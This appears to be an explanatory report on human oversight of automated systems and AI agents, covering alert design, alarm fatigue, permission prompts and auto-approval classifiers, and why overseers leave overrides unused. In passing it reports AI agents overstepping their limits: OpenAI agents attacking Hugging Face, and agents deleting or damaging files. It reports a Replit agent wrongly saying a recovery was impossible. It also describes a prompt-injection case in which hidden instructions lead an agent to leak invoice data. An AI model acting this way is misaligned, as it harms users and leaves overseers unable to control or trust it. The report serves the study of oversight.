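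Recordings from real roads suggest why the buffer matters. In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 video clips of 364 drivers taking over from driver assistance, which drivers may do without a request from the car. In 2,031 of these takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of those cases, the minimum time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds) was shorter in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before.

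This doesn't prove that the drivers made things worse, because they tend to step in when a gap is already closing, and brakes take time to slow a car. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its minimum about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. A researcher who stops measuring at the driver's first input will miss the most dangerous moment.

### Why the window must be longer than average

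A window based on the average response time will often be too short. Zhang and colleagues point out that collision risk depends on the slowest responses, not the mean. Their data also underestimate how long people take, because the published averages leave out drivers who never responded. Nearly all the studies used simulators, where drivers may sense less danger than on a road. Wang and Zhou cite an earlier study of non-urgent takeovers in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds.

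The manager's response times will vary too. In the timeline she needed 50 minutes to notice the message and 58 for everything else. Assume the 58 minutes are fixed and the time to notice follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 50 minutes, so most delays are short and a few are very long. With a window of 108 minutes, her average total, she would be too late 37% of the time (e^(−50/50)). With a three-hour window she would be late about 9% of the time (e^(−122/50)). To be late only 1% of the time she would need 288 minutes, so the agent would have to send its message by 12:12.

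### How false alarms teach people to ignore alerts

More time doesn't help a manager who has stopped reading the messages. A firm may alert her only when a payment looks suspicious, but most of those alerts can still be false, even if the software is fairly accurate.

Imagine software that flags 90% of fraudulent payments and wrongly flags 5% of legitimate ones. The share of its alerts that are true depends on how common fraud is:

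Share of alerts that are true = (fraud rate × 0.90) ÷ (fraud rate × 0.90 + (1 − fraud rate) × 0.05)

| Fraud rate | True alerts in 5,000 payments | False alerts | Share of alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 90 | 245 | 27% |
| 1 in 500 | 9 | about 250 | 3.5% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 0.9 | about 250 | 0.4% |

The software is equally good in all three rows. But at a firm with little fraud, the manager could spend about 42 hours investigating 250 alerts, at ten minutes each, and find one real case or none. That may be worthwhile if the payments are for €40,000, but not if they are for €200.

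Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, found that about 90% of participants responded to alarms roughly as often as the alarms were true. At a fraud rate of 1 in 500, 3.5% of the manager's alerts would be true, so if she did the same, she would look into 3.5% of them. Unless she could tell the true alerts from the false ones, she would catch only about 3% of the frauds, even though the software flagged 90% of them.

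Frequent false alarms are a large problem in hospitals. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) reported more than 2.5 million alarms from 461 intensive-care patients in 31 days. Most were silent, but staff still heard 187 alarms per bed per day. The researchers examined 12,671 alarms for abnormal heart rhythms and judged 88.8% false.

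A 2006 review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, found that doctors also overrode between 49% and 96% of the warnings that appeared when they prescribed drugs. An "override" here means dismissing the alert, so it is closer to the manager's silence than to her veto. Many of these decisions were probably sensible. In three of the studies reviewed, harm from a drug followed between 2.3% and 6% of the dismissed alerts. But a doctor who dismisses nearly all warnings will eventually dismiss one that mattered.

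The firm could make its software more selective. If 1 payment in 500 is fraudulent, the software could wrongly flag at most about one legitimate payment in 550 for half its alerts to be true. It now wrongly flags one in 20. A stricter setting would usually also miss more frauds. It may be better to send different alerts through different channels. An alert about a large payment to a new account could ring the manager's phone, while small oddities go into a daily list. Replacing alerts with requests for approval might not solve the problem, because requests can cause similar fatigue.

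### A warning 0.2 seconds before a crash

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. According to the NTSB's final report, the car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software then classified her as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and did not predict her path correctly. It registered an imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before the impact.

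Uber relied on the operator to intervene in an emergency, but the NTSB's preliminary report stated that the company had not designed the system to alert her when emergency braking was needed. Uber had also programmed the car to suppress hard braking for one second after it detected an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The final report, however, records an alert that sounded as the car began to slow, 0.2 seconds before impact. Even the fastest average takeover time in the studies that Zhang and colleagues reviewed was more than three times that long.

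An alert at 5.6 seconds would have given the operator more time than most drivers in those studies needed to respond. It might still have been too late, since she was looking down at her phone, and the NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. The software also hadn't yet detected that Herzberg was in danger. If it had sounded an alert for every object it couldn't classify, operators might soon have learned to ignore the alerts. But once the software had detected an emergency, there was no good reason not to alert the operator, who was supposed to respond.

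### Ninety-seven emails that nobody treated as alerts

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, received its warning much earlier. When its technicians installed new trading software in the summer of 2012, they missed one of eight servers. That server still held an old function called Power Peg, which the new orders would set off when the software went into use on 1 August.

At about 8:01 a.m. on August 1, 2012, a system at the trading firm Knight Capital began automatically emailing a group of employees an error message that read "Power Peg disabled", according to a 2013 order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. It had sent 97 of these emails by the time the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its employees generally didn't read them when they arrived. After the market opened, one of its servers sent out millions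 of unwanted orders. Knight lost more than $460 million on the trades it made in about 45 minutes.

The employees had almost an hour and a half to prevent this, which was probably enough to take a server offline. But the emails gave no consequence, deadline or instructions. The word "disabled" might even have reassured someone who didn't know the history of Power Peg. A better email would have warned that one server was running old code and told the employees to disconnect it before 9:30. To generate such an email automatically, however, Knight would have needed software that checked whether all eight servers matched.

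Once the employees knew something was wrong, they still didn't know what to do about it. While trying to stop the orders, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses.

### Notice that comes after the event

OpenAI learned about its agents' attack on Hugging Face too late to veto it. The attack took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, and Hugging Face made it public on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company established only on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its own agents had probably been responsible.

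Hugging Face had stopped the intrusion on its own systems, but it didn't know the source, so it couldn't ask OpenAI to shut the agents down. To be useful, a warning has to identify the system responsible and reach someone who can shut it down.

### What to put in the message

A notification that the manager can act on needs to state the action, its consequence, the deadline, whether anyone can reverse the action, and how to stop it.

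| What to state | Example | What may happen if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| The action | "The agent will pay this supplier €40,000 today." | She can't tell which payment the message is about |
| The consequence | "The money will go to an account we have never used." | She sees no reason to check it |
| The deadline | "If you do nothing by 16:45, the payment will go out." | She waits for the agent to ask her |
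| Whether it is reversible | "The bank may be unable to recover the money." | She lets it go and plans to sort it out later |
| How to stop it | "Press Reject in the bank's portal." | She replies to the message, and nobody reads the reply |

The payment leaves at 17:00, but the message gives a deadline of 16:45 because the bank takes ten minutes to cancel it. A manager who read "17:00" and pressed the button at 16:58 would be too late. The statement about whether the payment can be reversed should come from the bank's rules, because an agent that writes it anew each time may get it wrong. Replit's agent, for example, said a recovery was impossible, but the recovery worked.

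We can partly check this list against two studies of oversight interfaces. In 2025 workshops run by Faas and colleagues, twelve participants checked an AI's marking of student tests and designed their own interfaces. They wanted to see how confident the AI was and which parts of an answer had led to its mark. They also wanted to group or sort the tests so that they could start with the most important ones. These preferences support stating the consequence and suggest adding the reason for the alert. For example, adding "the account number changed yesterday" to "suspicious payment" gives the manager something to ask the supplier about.

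Two of the four groups left out a button for accepting or rejecting each test, and provided only one for finishing the whole task. They had found themselves marking every test again, and wanted the interface to remind them that their job was to oversee the AI. A notification with a veto could likewise offer "Reject" without "Accept". If the manager saw both buttons, she might assume the payment would wait until she pressed one. But with only "Reject", the firm couldn't tell whether she had read the message and agreed or had never seen it. A button marked "Seen" would solve this, as long as the message made clear the payment would go out whether or not she pressed it.

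*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-month study of eight university tutors who reviewed conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant, and gave feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The tutors complained that the work was repetitive, and seven of the eight didn't know whether their feedback had any effect. In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface. The tutors particularly valued a filter that let them choose which conversations to review and a page for sharing examples with each other.

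The tutors remained unsure whether their feedback mattered, and they had some reason to be, since the researchers had used it to change the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't make up for interventions that have no visible result. A better interface also can't settle what counts as a mistake. One tutor noticed that he had judged the same behaviour to be a problem in one conversation but not in another, and several asked for a common standard.

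Neither study can show whether the deadline or the statement about reversibility helps. The workshop participants had no urgent decisions to make, and the tutors reviewed conversations that had already ended. Both studies were also small, and neither measured how many errors people caught with different interfaces. The case for including a deadline and a statement about reversibility comes from the timing research and the accidents.

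The tutors' complaints point to two things missing from the five-item list. The manager needs a standard for her decision, such as "reject any payment to a new account unless the supplier has confirmed it by phone". The firm has to set that rule, but the message can repeat it. She also needs a second message after she has acted: "The bank has cancelled this payment. No money has left the account."

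## What do people do when they approve or interrupt AI agents?

Most of the evidence on how people handle an agent's requests comes from programmers, who adopted AI agents early. A coding agent such as Anthropic's Claude Code edits files in a developer's project and runs commands on the developer's computer. Until August 2026, Claude Code's default setting was an approval gate, which required permission before each command or file change. A careless approval can let a one-line command delete a database.

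### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an experiment that tested how well people use permission prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, one permission prompt displayed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text was false, so approving it did no damage.

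The testers refused the dangerous command 143 times, or 13.6% of the time. Anthropic also gave the same commands to "auto mode", a setting in which a classifier (here, an AI model that allows or blocks each action) takes the person's place. It blocked 937 of them, or 89%. In 800 cases the classifier blocked a command that the tester had approved, and in 6 cases the reverse happened. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

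| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both the testers and the classifier would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone, because the testers caught only about 5% of the commands that the classifier missed.

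The testers also did worse later in a session. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people, and those who clicked fastest may have been the most likely to reach 50 prompts. Fatigue may therefore explain only part of the drop.

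The testers were not risking their own projects and had little idea which commands to expect. A developer would probably check a command more carefully if it deleted her own database. But people who know they are being evaluated are probably more careful than usual. The experiment also measured each person only once, and the company that ran it sells the product that performed better. These weaknesses would have to be very large to reverse a gap between 13.6% and 89%, but they are a good reason not to treat 13.6% as the rate for developers in general.

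### Other experiments with planted errors

People caught more in experiments by university researchers, under easier conditions. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested a danger that a single prompt can hide. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only the summary totals from some supplier invoices. Instructions hidden in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so the request looks harmless to anyone who doesn't know how the agent made the file.

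Eighty unpaid volunteers each judged twelve requests, half of them unsafe, on one of four screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
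| The same facts, with a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information, which also made the work more demanding. The consequence statement, which read in part "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows," had an uncertain extra benefit over the log. After adjustment, unsafe approvals were 7.9 percentage points lower with the statement (95% interval, 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). Even with the best screen, people approved about a quarter of the unsafe requests, though half of all requests were unsafe and they had nothing else to do. Spotting a bad request is much harder for a finance manager who sees one fraud in 500 payments.

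Catching mistakes in finished work is no easier. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't reveal. Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 such defects. In 79% of the cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. An obvious failure seemed to make them more careful, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after an obvious one, and 1 of 11 when a correct piece of work came in between. These last two samples are small, and the tasks varied widely in difficulty.

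*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a Microsoft browser agent, each with twelve people. Most of the researchers worked at Microsoft. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes, and ten of twelve completed attempts produced a wrong answer. In the third study, a redesigned display helped people find errors faster but didn't make their judgements meaningfully more accurate. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

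Supervision looked more useful in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which tested web pages designed to manipulate their users. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when they supervised an agent. But they focused on the path the agent chose and noticed less of the rest of the page, so they could still miss a trick outside that path.

### Why people reject plans but approve commands

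According to Anthropic, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts in ordinary use. This doesn't show that they are careless, because if one command in a hundred deserved refusal, someone who judged every command correctly would still approve 99%. The experiment, where the right answer was always to refuse, is better evidence of inattention.

Claude Code can also present a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans, thirteen times the 3% rejection rate implied by the 97% approval rate, even though the users and the product are the same.

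One likely reason is that people have views about the plan. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions and estimated that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A developer knows which feature she wants, but she may not understand a command for moving files, or may have no opinion on it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of file damage by agents, lists uninformative approval prompts as a factor in 31 of them. It points out that a prompt to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code that file contains.

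Developers' accounts fit this explanation. Wu, Wermke and colleagues surveyed 203 users of coding agents about why they step in (*From Delegation to Action Approval*, 2026). The most common reasons were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or had changed more than the user asked (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. People seem to intervene most readily when the agent departs from what they wanted.

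A user who rejects a plan hasn't necessarily spotted a danger, though. They may just be asking for changes, and some products make that easier. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes tools that let the user edit an action or attach comments instead of just approving or rejecting it. Plans also come up less often than commands, and at a point when changing course takes little work. Anthropic's experiment included planted dangerous commands but no planted dangerous plans, so it can't show whether people would have noticed more of the dangers in a plan.

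Approving a plan also leaves the later steps unchecked. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. The developers put effort into planning with the agent and reviewing its output, but rarely watched it work. Many judged the finished work partly by how good the plan had looked.

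Even among developers in Wu and colleagues' survey who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. The figure for the other developers was 67%, too small a difference to rule out chance. Awareness of the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. Among those who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more casually. All of these figures are self-reported.

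The contrast suggests asking people questions that draw on something they know and the agent doesn't. An agent could start by asking the finance manager "Should new suppliers be paid this week?" rather than "Send this instruction to the bank's server?" It could then stop again only before a few serious actions, and spell out the consequence of each. Of the developers surveyed, 65% wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical or sensitive code.

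### From approving to interrupting

Users who tire of permission prompts can switch many of them off. By June 2026, nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let the agent run certain commands without asking. Many of these rules let it run any program in a language such as Python, and so do almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks bypassed altogether, which left users to interrupt the agent rather than approve its actions.

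Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows the same change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions behind them let Claude Code run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions the share had risen to over 40%. Over a similar range, interruptions also became more common. New users, with around ten sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of its turns, and experienced users in about 9%. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

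These trends are compatible because approval is not the only form of control. A user who approves every step can redirect the agent at the next prompt, so she has little reason to interrupt. Once she turns off the prompts, interrupting is the main way to redirect the agent before it finishes. We would therefore expect these figures if people were moving from approval to override. Part of the change may come from the product's default setting, which started everyone with approval prompts, including some people who would have turned them off from the first day.

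More interruptions don't necessarily mean better oversight. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input anyway. The reasons for interrupting also have little to do with danger. The most common was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Another 7% of users' interruptions came when they already had enough help to continue alone. Nobody counted the harmful actions that users failed to interrupt, so the share they stopped is unknown.

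The number of actions the agent takes per turn also matters. In the analysis of 400,000 sessions, each prompt from a novice led to about five actions, and each prompt from an expert led to about twelve. If new and experienced users differed in the same way, interrupting 5% of turns would mean one interruption per 100 actions for new users, and interrupting 9% would mean 0.75 for experienced users. Experienced users would then interrupt a larger share of turns but a smaller share of actions. The comparison is rough because "expert" in that analysis meant expertise in the task rather than practice with the tool.

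Fewer interventions can also be a good sign. Between August and December 2025, interventions by Anthropic's staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Visible activity is a poor measure of attention. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of their time not typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, and took nearly twice as long, presumably because they were reading.

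### A classifier in the approver's place

Anthropic responded to its findings by taking most of the decisions away from the user. From 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another default. In October Anthropic announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an earlier version in which the agent could read files and edit those inside the project without any check. Other actions, such as most shell commands, went to the classifier. A fast first stage blocked anything doubtful, and a slower second stage reviewed what the first had blocked. The classifier received the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent couldn't use them to get a blocked action approved.

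When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If it is running unattended and can't ask for approval, the process ends instead.

OpenAI made a similar change in April 2026. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a restricted area of the computer, and needs approval to act outside it. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes an option in which a second agent approves or refuses these requests. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, this changes the reviewer but not the sandbox or its limits. OpenAI reports that sessions with this option stop for a person about 200 times less often, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of the requests it receives.

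A classifier doesn't get tired, but it can be wrong about what the user wanted. In Anthropic's tests of the earlier version, it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed change hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history. Users have an advantage over the classifier because they know what they meant, but the experiment with 1,053 testers was poorly suited to measuring this advantage because the testers were working on somebody else's project. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

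Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how serious the harm in each session was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and the model may have graded some sessions wrongly. The percentages also don't account for how often each kind of session was flagged. If the system flagged auto-mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often (6.3 ÷ 2.4), serious unrequested harm would be more common per session in auto mode overall.

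A third test measured resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 attempts, and none succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so nearly all of this resistance came from the models themselves.

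The programmer Simon Willison agreed that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed out that it would still let through 11% of the dangerous commands in the experiment. The risk rises if an agent keeps trying. If each dangerous attempt had an independent 11% chance of passing, at least one of three would get through about 30% of the time (1 − 0.89³). The return to manual approval after three blocks limits the number of attempts, but a dangerous command can get through before then.

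### What the user now has to know

In auto mode, the user can override what the classifier allows, but first she has to know that the mode is on. Existing Claude Code users who haven't set a default receive a notice of the change. People who start with auto mode as their default may rarely see a permission prompt, so they need another way to learn that they can interrupt the agent or switch to manual approval with a keyboard shortcut or a menu.

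She also has to know that the classifier may not check edits inside her project, so she has to review those herself. Even with the classifier, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

When a permission prompt returns after three blocks, the user has more reason to be suspicious of it than of the ones she used to see, because the classifier has just flagged three of the agent's actions as dangerous. If she approves it out of habit, she could allow what the classifier was blocking. If she has left the agent to work overnight, the prompt may go unanswered until morning, which is safe but may surprise her.

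Switching from auto mode to manual approval can leave some of an agent's actions unchecked. Auto mode ignores rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, but it doesn't delete them, and they apply again as soon as the user changes mode. If she once allowed every Python program to run without a prompt and now switches to manual approval to check a delicate job herself, the agent can run any Python program without her approval or the classifier's. To prevent this, she has to remove the old rule before she switches.

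## Why do overseers leave a known override unused, or use it wrongly?

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of a moving escalator at Davis station, near Boston, which caught his clothing and pulled it tight around his neck. More than a dozen people walked past him. Hoodline's *MBTA Chief Reacts After Davis Square Escalator Death* (2026) reports that about 18 minutes passed before anyone called 911, and more than 22 before a transit employee pressed the red stop button. McCluskey died ten days later.

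Pressing a stop button would have taken a second. The escalator had one at each end, and anyone may press them, the transit authority said in a statement reported in Atlanta Black Star's *'He Was Somebody'* (2026).

The surveillance video shows what the riders did, but not why. Some may not have realised that McCluskey was in danger. A motionless man on a station floor before dawn can look drunk or asleep, and the person who called 911 could not tell whether he was breathing, according to the Thai news site The Thaiger. The same report describes a man who pulled at McCluskey's leg for a few seconds and then gave up. He had evidently seen that something was wrong and was willing to help, but he may not have known about the button or thought of it. Nothing in the video suggests that riders believed they weren't allowed to stop the escalator, or feared hurting someone by stopping it, but the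 video doesn't rule out these explanations.

Hoodline suggests the bystander effect, in which people hold back because they aren't sure they are seeing an emergency and expect someone else to deal with it. In John Darley and Bibb Latané's 1968 experiment, 85% of participants who thought they alone could hear a person having a seizure went for help before it ended, compared with 31% of those who thought four others could hear it too. The effect may have played a part at Davis, but with only a dozen or so riders in 22 minutes, some of them were probably alone with him.

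On 31 July the same escalator caught a woman's clothing, and WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider ahead of her pressed the stop button. The woman escaped with a hand injury. The transit authority had publicised the buttons by then, which may have helped. But this rider was right beside the woman when she fell, whereas many of the riders in February came upon a man already lying still, so the two accidents can't show how much the publicity mattered.

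### Being able to act, and being able to afford it

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that an organisation has to assign to particular people and train them to do. Nobody had given the riders the job of watching the escalator, so by that definition they weren't overseers. The employee on duty had started at 4:45 and was still opening the station.

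Gaube and colleagues separate two conditions for a successful intervention. "Oversight capability" is whether the overseer has the authority, skill, willingness and accurate picture of the situation needed to intervene, and can coordinate with other overseers. "Intervention feasibility" covers whether an action is available, whether it would address the danger, and how much effort, expense, reputational harm and risk it would involve.

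Stopping the escalator at Davis was about as feasible as an intervention can be, so the failure there was one of capability. In other cases, the overseer is capable of intervening but can't feasibly do so. For example, a finance manager might be nearly sure that an invoice is false and have full authority to reject it, but know that the supplier will halt deliveries if payment is late, which would close her firm's factory. A second supplier would help her much more than training, because the factory could then stay open if she rejected the invoice.

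The two conditions overlap, because people are less willing to use an override when doing so has serious downsides for them. Distinguishing between the conditions still helps in choosing a remedy. Automation bias, complacency, lost awareness, lost skill and doubt about their authority all reduce overseers' capability. Fear of stopping the system wrongly is partly a feasibility problem, which the organisation can change.

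### Accepting the answer and no longer checking

Automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's answer, can lead overseers to leave an override unused. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast scans alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The radiologists could override a suggestion by entering a different rating. In the main test, 12 of the 40 suggestions were deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the scans correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced rated 19.8% correctly and the most experienced 45.5%.

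Experience only partly protected the radiologists. They had the scan in front of them and the training to read it, but the wrong suggestion still swayed them. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to anchoring, in which people are more likely to agree with a recommendation if they see it before forming their own view. If the agent marks an invoice "matched, low risk", the finance manager may look for reasons to agree.

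Complacency affects whether an overseer looks for faults at all. In an experiment by Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993), volunteers did two tasks by hand while an automated system dealt with engine faults and occasionally missed one. When the system's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about 33% of the faults it missed. When its reliability rose and fell every ten minutes, they caught about 82%. The difference disappeared when watching the engine display was their only task.

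These volunteers could catch the faults when they had no other work, so they probably weren't lazy. They had moved their attention to tasks that seemed to need it more, which is reasonable when a machine rarely fails. The finance manager will almost always have other work, so telling her to pay closer attention probably won't be enough.

### Losing track and losing skill

Even an overseer who is watching the system may no longer understand what she sees. In *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation*, Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) had people make route-planning decisions with different amounts of automated help, then made the automation fail. After the failure, people who had relied on full automation took longer to decide than those who had worked by hand. They noticed the relevant facts about as well as the manual group, but were worse at working out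 what those facts meant.

Years of relying on automation can leave an overseer less prepared to take over. Lisanne Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control, argues that automating most of a job can make the remaining part harder. Designers automate a task because they think people do it unreliably, then ask a person to check that the machine is doing it properly. They also leave her the situations they couldn't work out how to automate. When she has to take over, something has usually gone wrong, so she needs more skill than usual, but she has had little practice because the machine normally does the work. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may require the greatest investment in training.

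Some evidence of skill loss comes from four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after the centres introduced it. The share in which doctors found at least one such growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. This was not a randomised trial, so changes in the patients or the workload could account for part of the fall.

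Mitchell and colleagues apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer." They consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, and reply that users evaluate results a search engine has already returned, but have to follow an agent's actions as they happen. That difference is real, but it doesn't show how much skill people lose or how quickly, and most of the evidence about skill concerns other tools. A programmer who supervises agents all day may also get better at supervising them, even as she gets worse at writing code.

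### Doubting one's authority

An overseer can also recognise a mistake and leave it alone because she isn't sure the decision is hers. The clearest experiments on this test whether people will overrule a senior colleague, not a machine. Charles Hofling and colleagues (1966) had an unknown doctor telephone 22 hospital nurses and order a dose of an unfamiliar drug that was twice the maximum printed on its label. Of the 22 nurses, 21 set out to give it before an observer stopped them.

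Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977) ran a similar test with a familiar drug and nurses who could consult their colleagues. Only 2 of 18 followed the order. The two studies took place a decade apart and differed in several ways, so we can't tell which difference mattered most. But people are probably more willing to overrule an authority when they understand the danger and can ask someone else.

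If the firm bought its invoice agent because it was "more accurate than staff", the manager may similarly feel that she is overruling an expert. A written rule that she may reject any payment without giving a reason would reduce her doubt, as would having a colleague she can call.

### Fearing the cost of a wrong stop

Suppose the manager thinks that a €40,000 payment has probability p of being fraudulent. Letting it through costs C if it is, and rejecting it costs B if it isn't. She should reject it when the expected loss from letting it through is larger:

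p·C > (1 − p)·B, which is the same as p > B ÷ (B + C)

If a late payment costs the firm €400 and a fraud costs €40,000, the overseer should reject any payment with more than about a 1% chance of being fraudulent. At a 5% chance, letting the payment through has an expected cost of €2,000, compared with €380 for rejecting it.

Mistakes may affect her quite differently from how they affect the firm. Suppliers may complain about her by name when she delays a legitimate payment, while her colleagues mostly blame the software for a fraud. If a missed fraud is only four times as bad for her as a complaint, her own threshold for rejecting a payment is 1 ÷ (1 + 4), or 20%. Even if she sees the risk, she will then let through payments with a 5% or even a 15% chance of being fraudulent, although the firm would want her to reject them all.

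People also tend to judge harm they cause by acting more severely than harm they allow. In a questionnaire study by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron (1990), many participants refused a hypothetical vaccine for a child even when it was less likely to kill the child than the disease was. These weren't real medical decisions, but the same reluctance could affect a manager who has to choose between stopping a payment herself and letting the agent make it.

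A firm can reduce B with a "Hold" button, and can reduce the overseer's personal risk by promising not to penalise her for stops made in good faith. Gaube and colleagues warn that organisations often do the opposite by setting productivity targets that reward people for accepting AI outputs quickly.

### More overriding is not better overriding

All these failures make people override too little, but whether overriding more often makes someone a better overseer depends on which actions she overrides.

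*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied staff who screened calls about possible child abuse in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. An algorithm gave each case a risk score, and the screener decided whether to open an investigation. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some miscalculated scores. Screeners were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was miscalculated, even though some overrides needed a supervisor's approval.

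This is better evidence than most laboratory experiments can provide, because the staff were making real decisions and the fault was accidental. The screeners could also compare the score with the caller's allegations and the family's records. But the "wrong" scores in this study were miscalculated, so it doesn't show that screeners could tell when a correctly calculated score was a poor prediction.

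*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), by Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang, examines judges' decisions about releasing defendants before trial. When judges overrode the algorithm, 90% of them did worse than the algorithm would have done, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% outperformed the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness.

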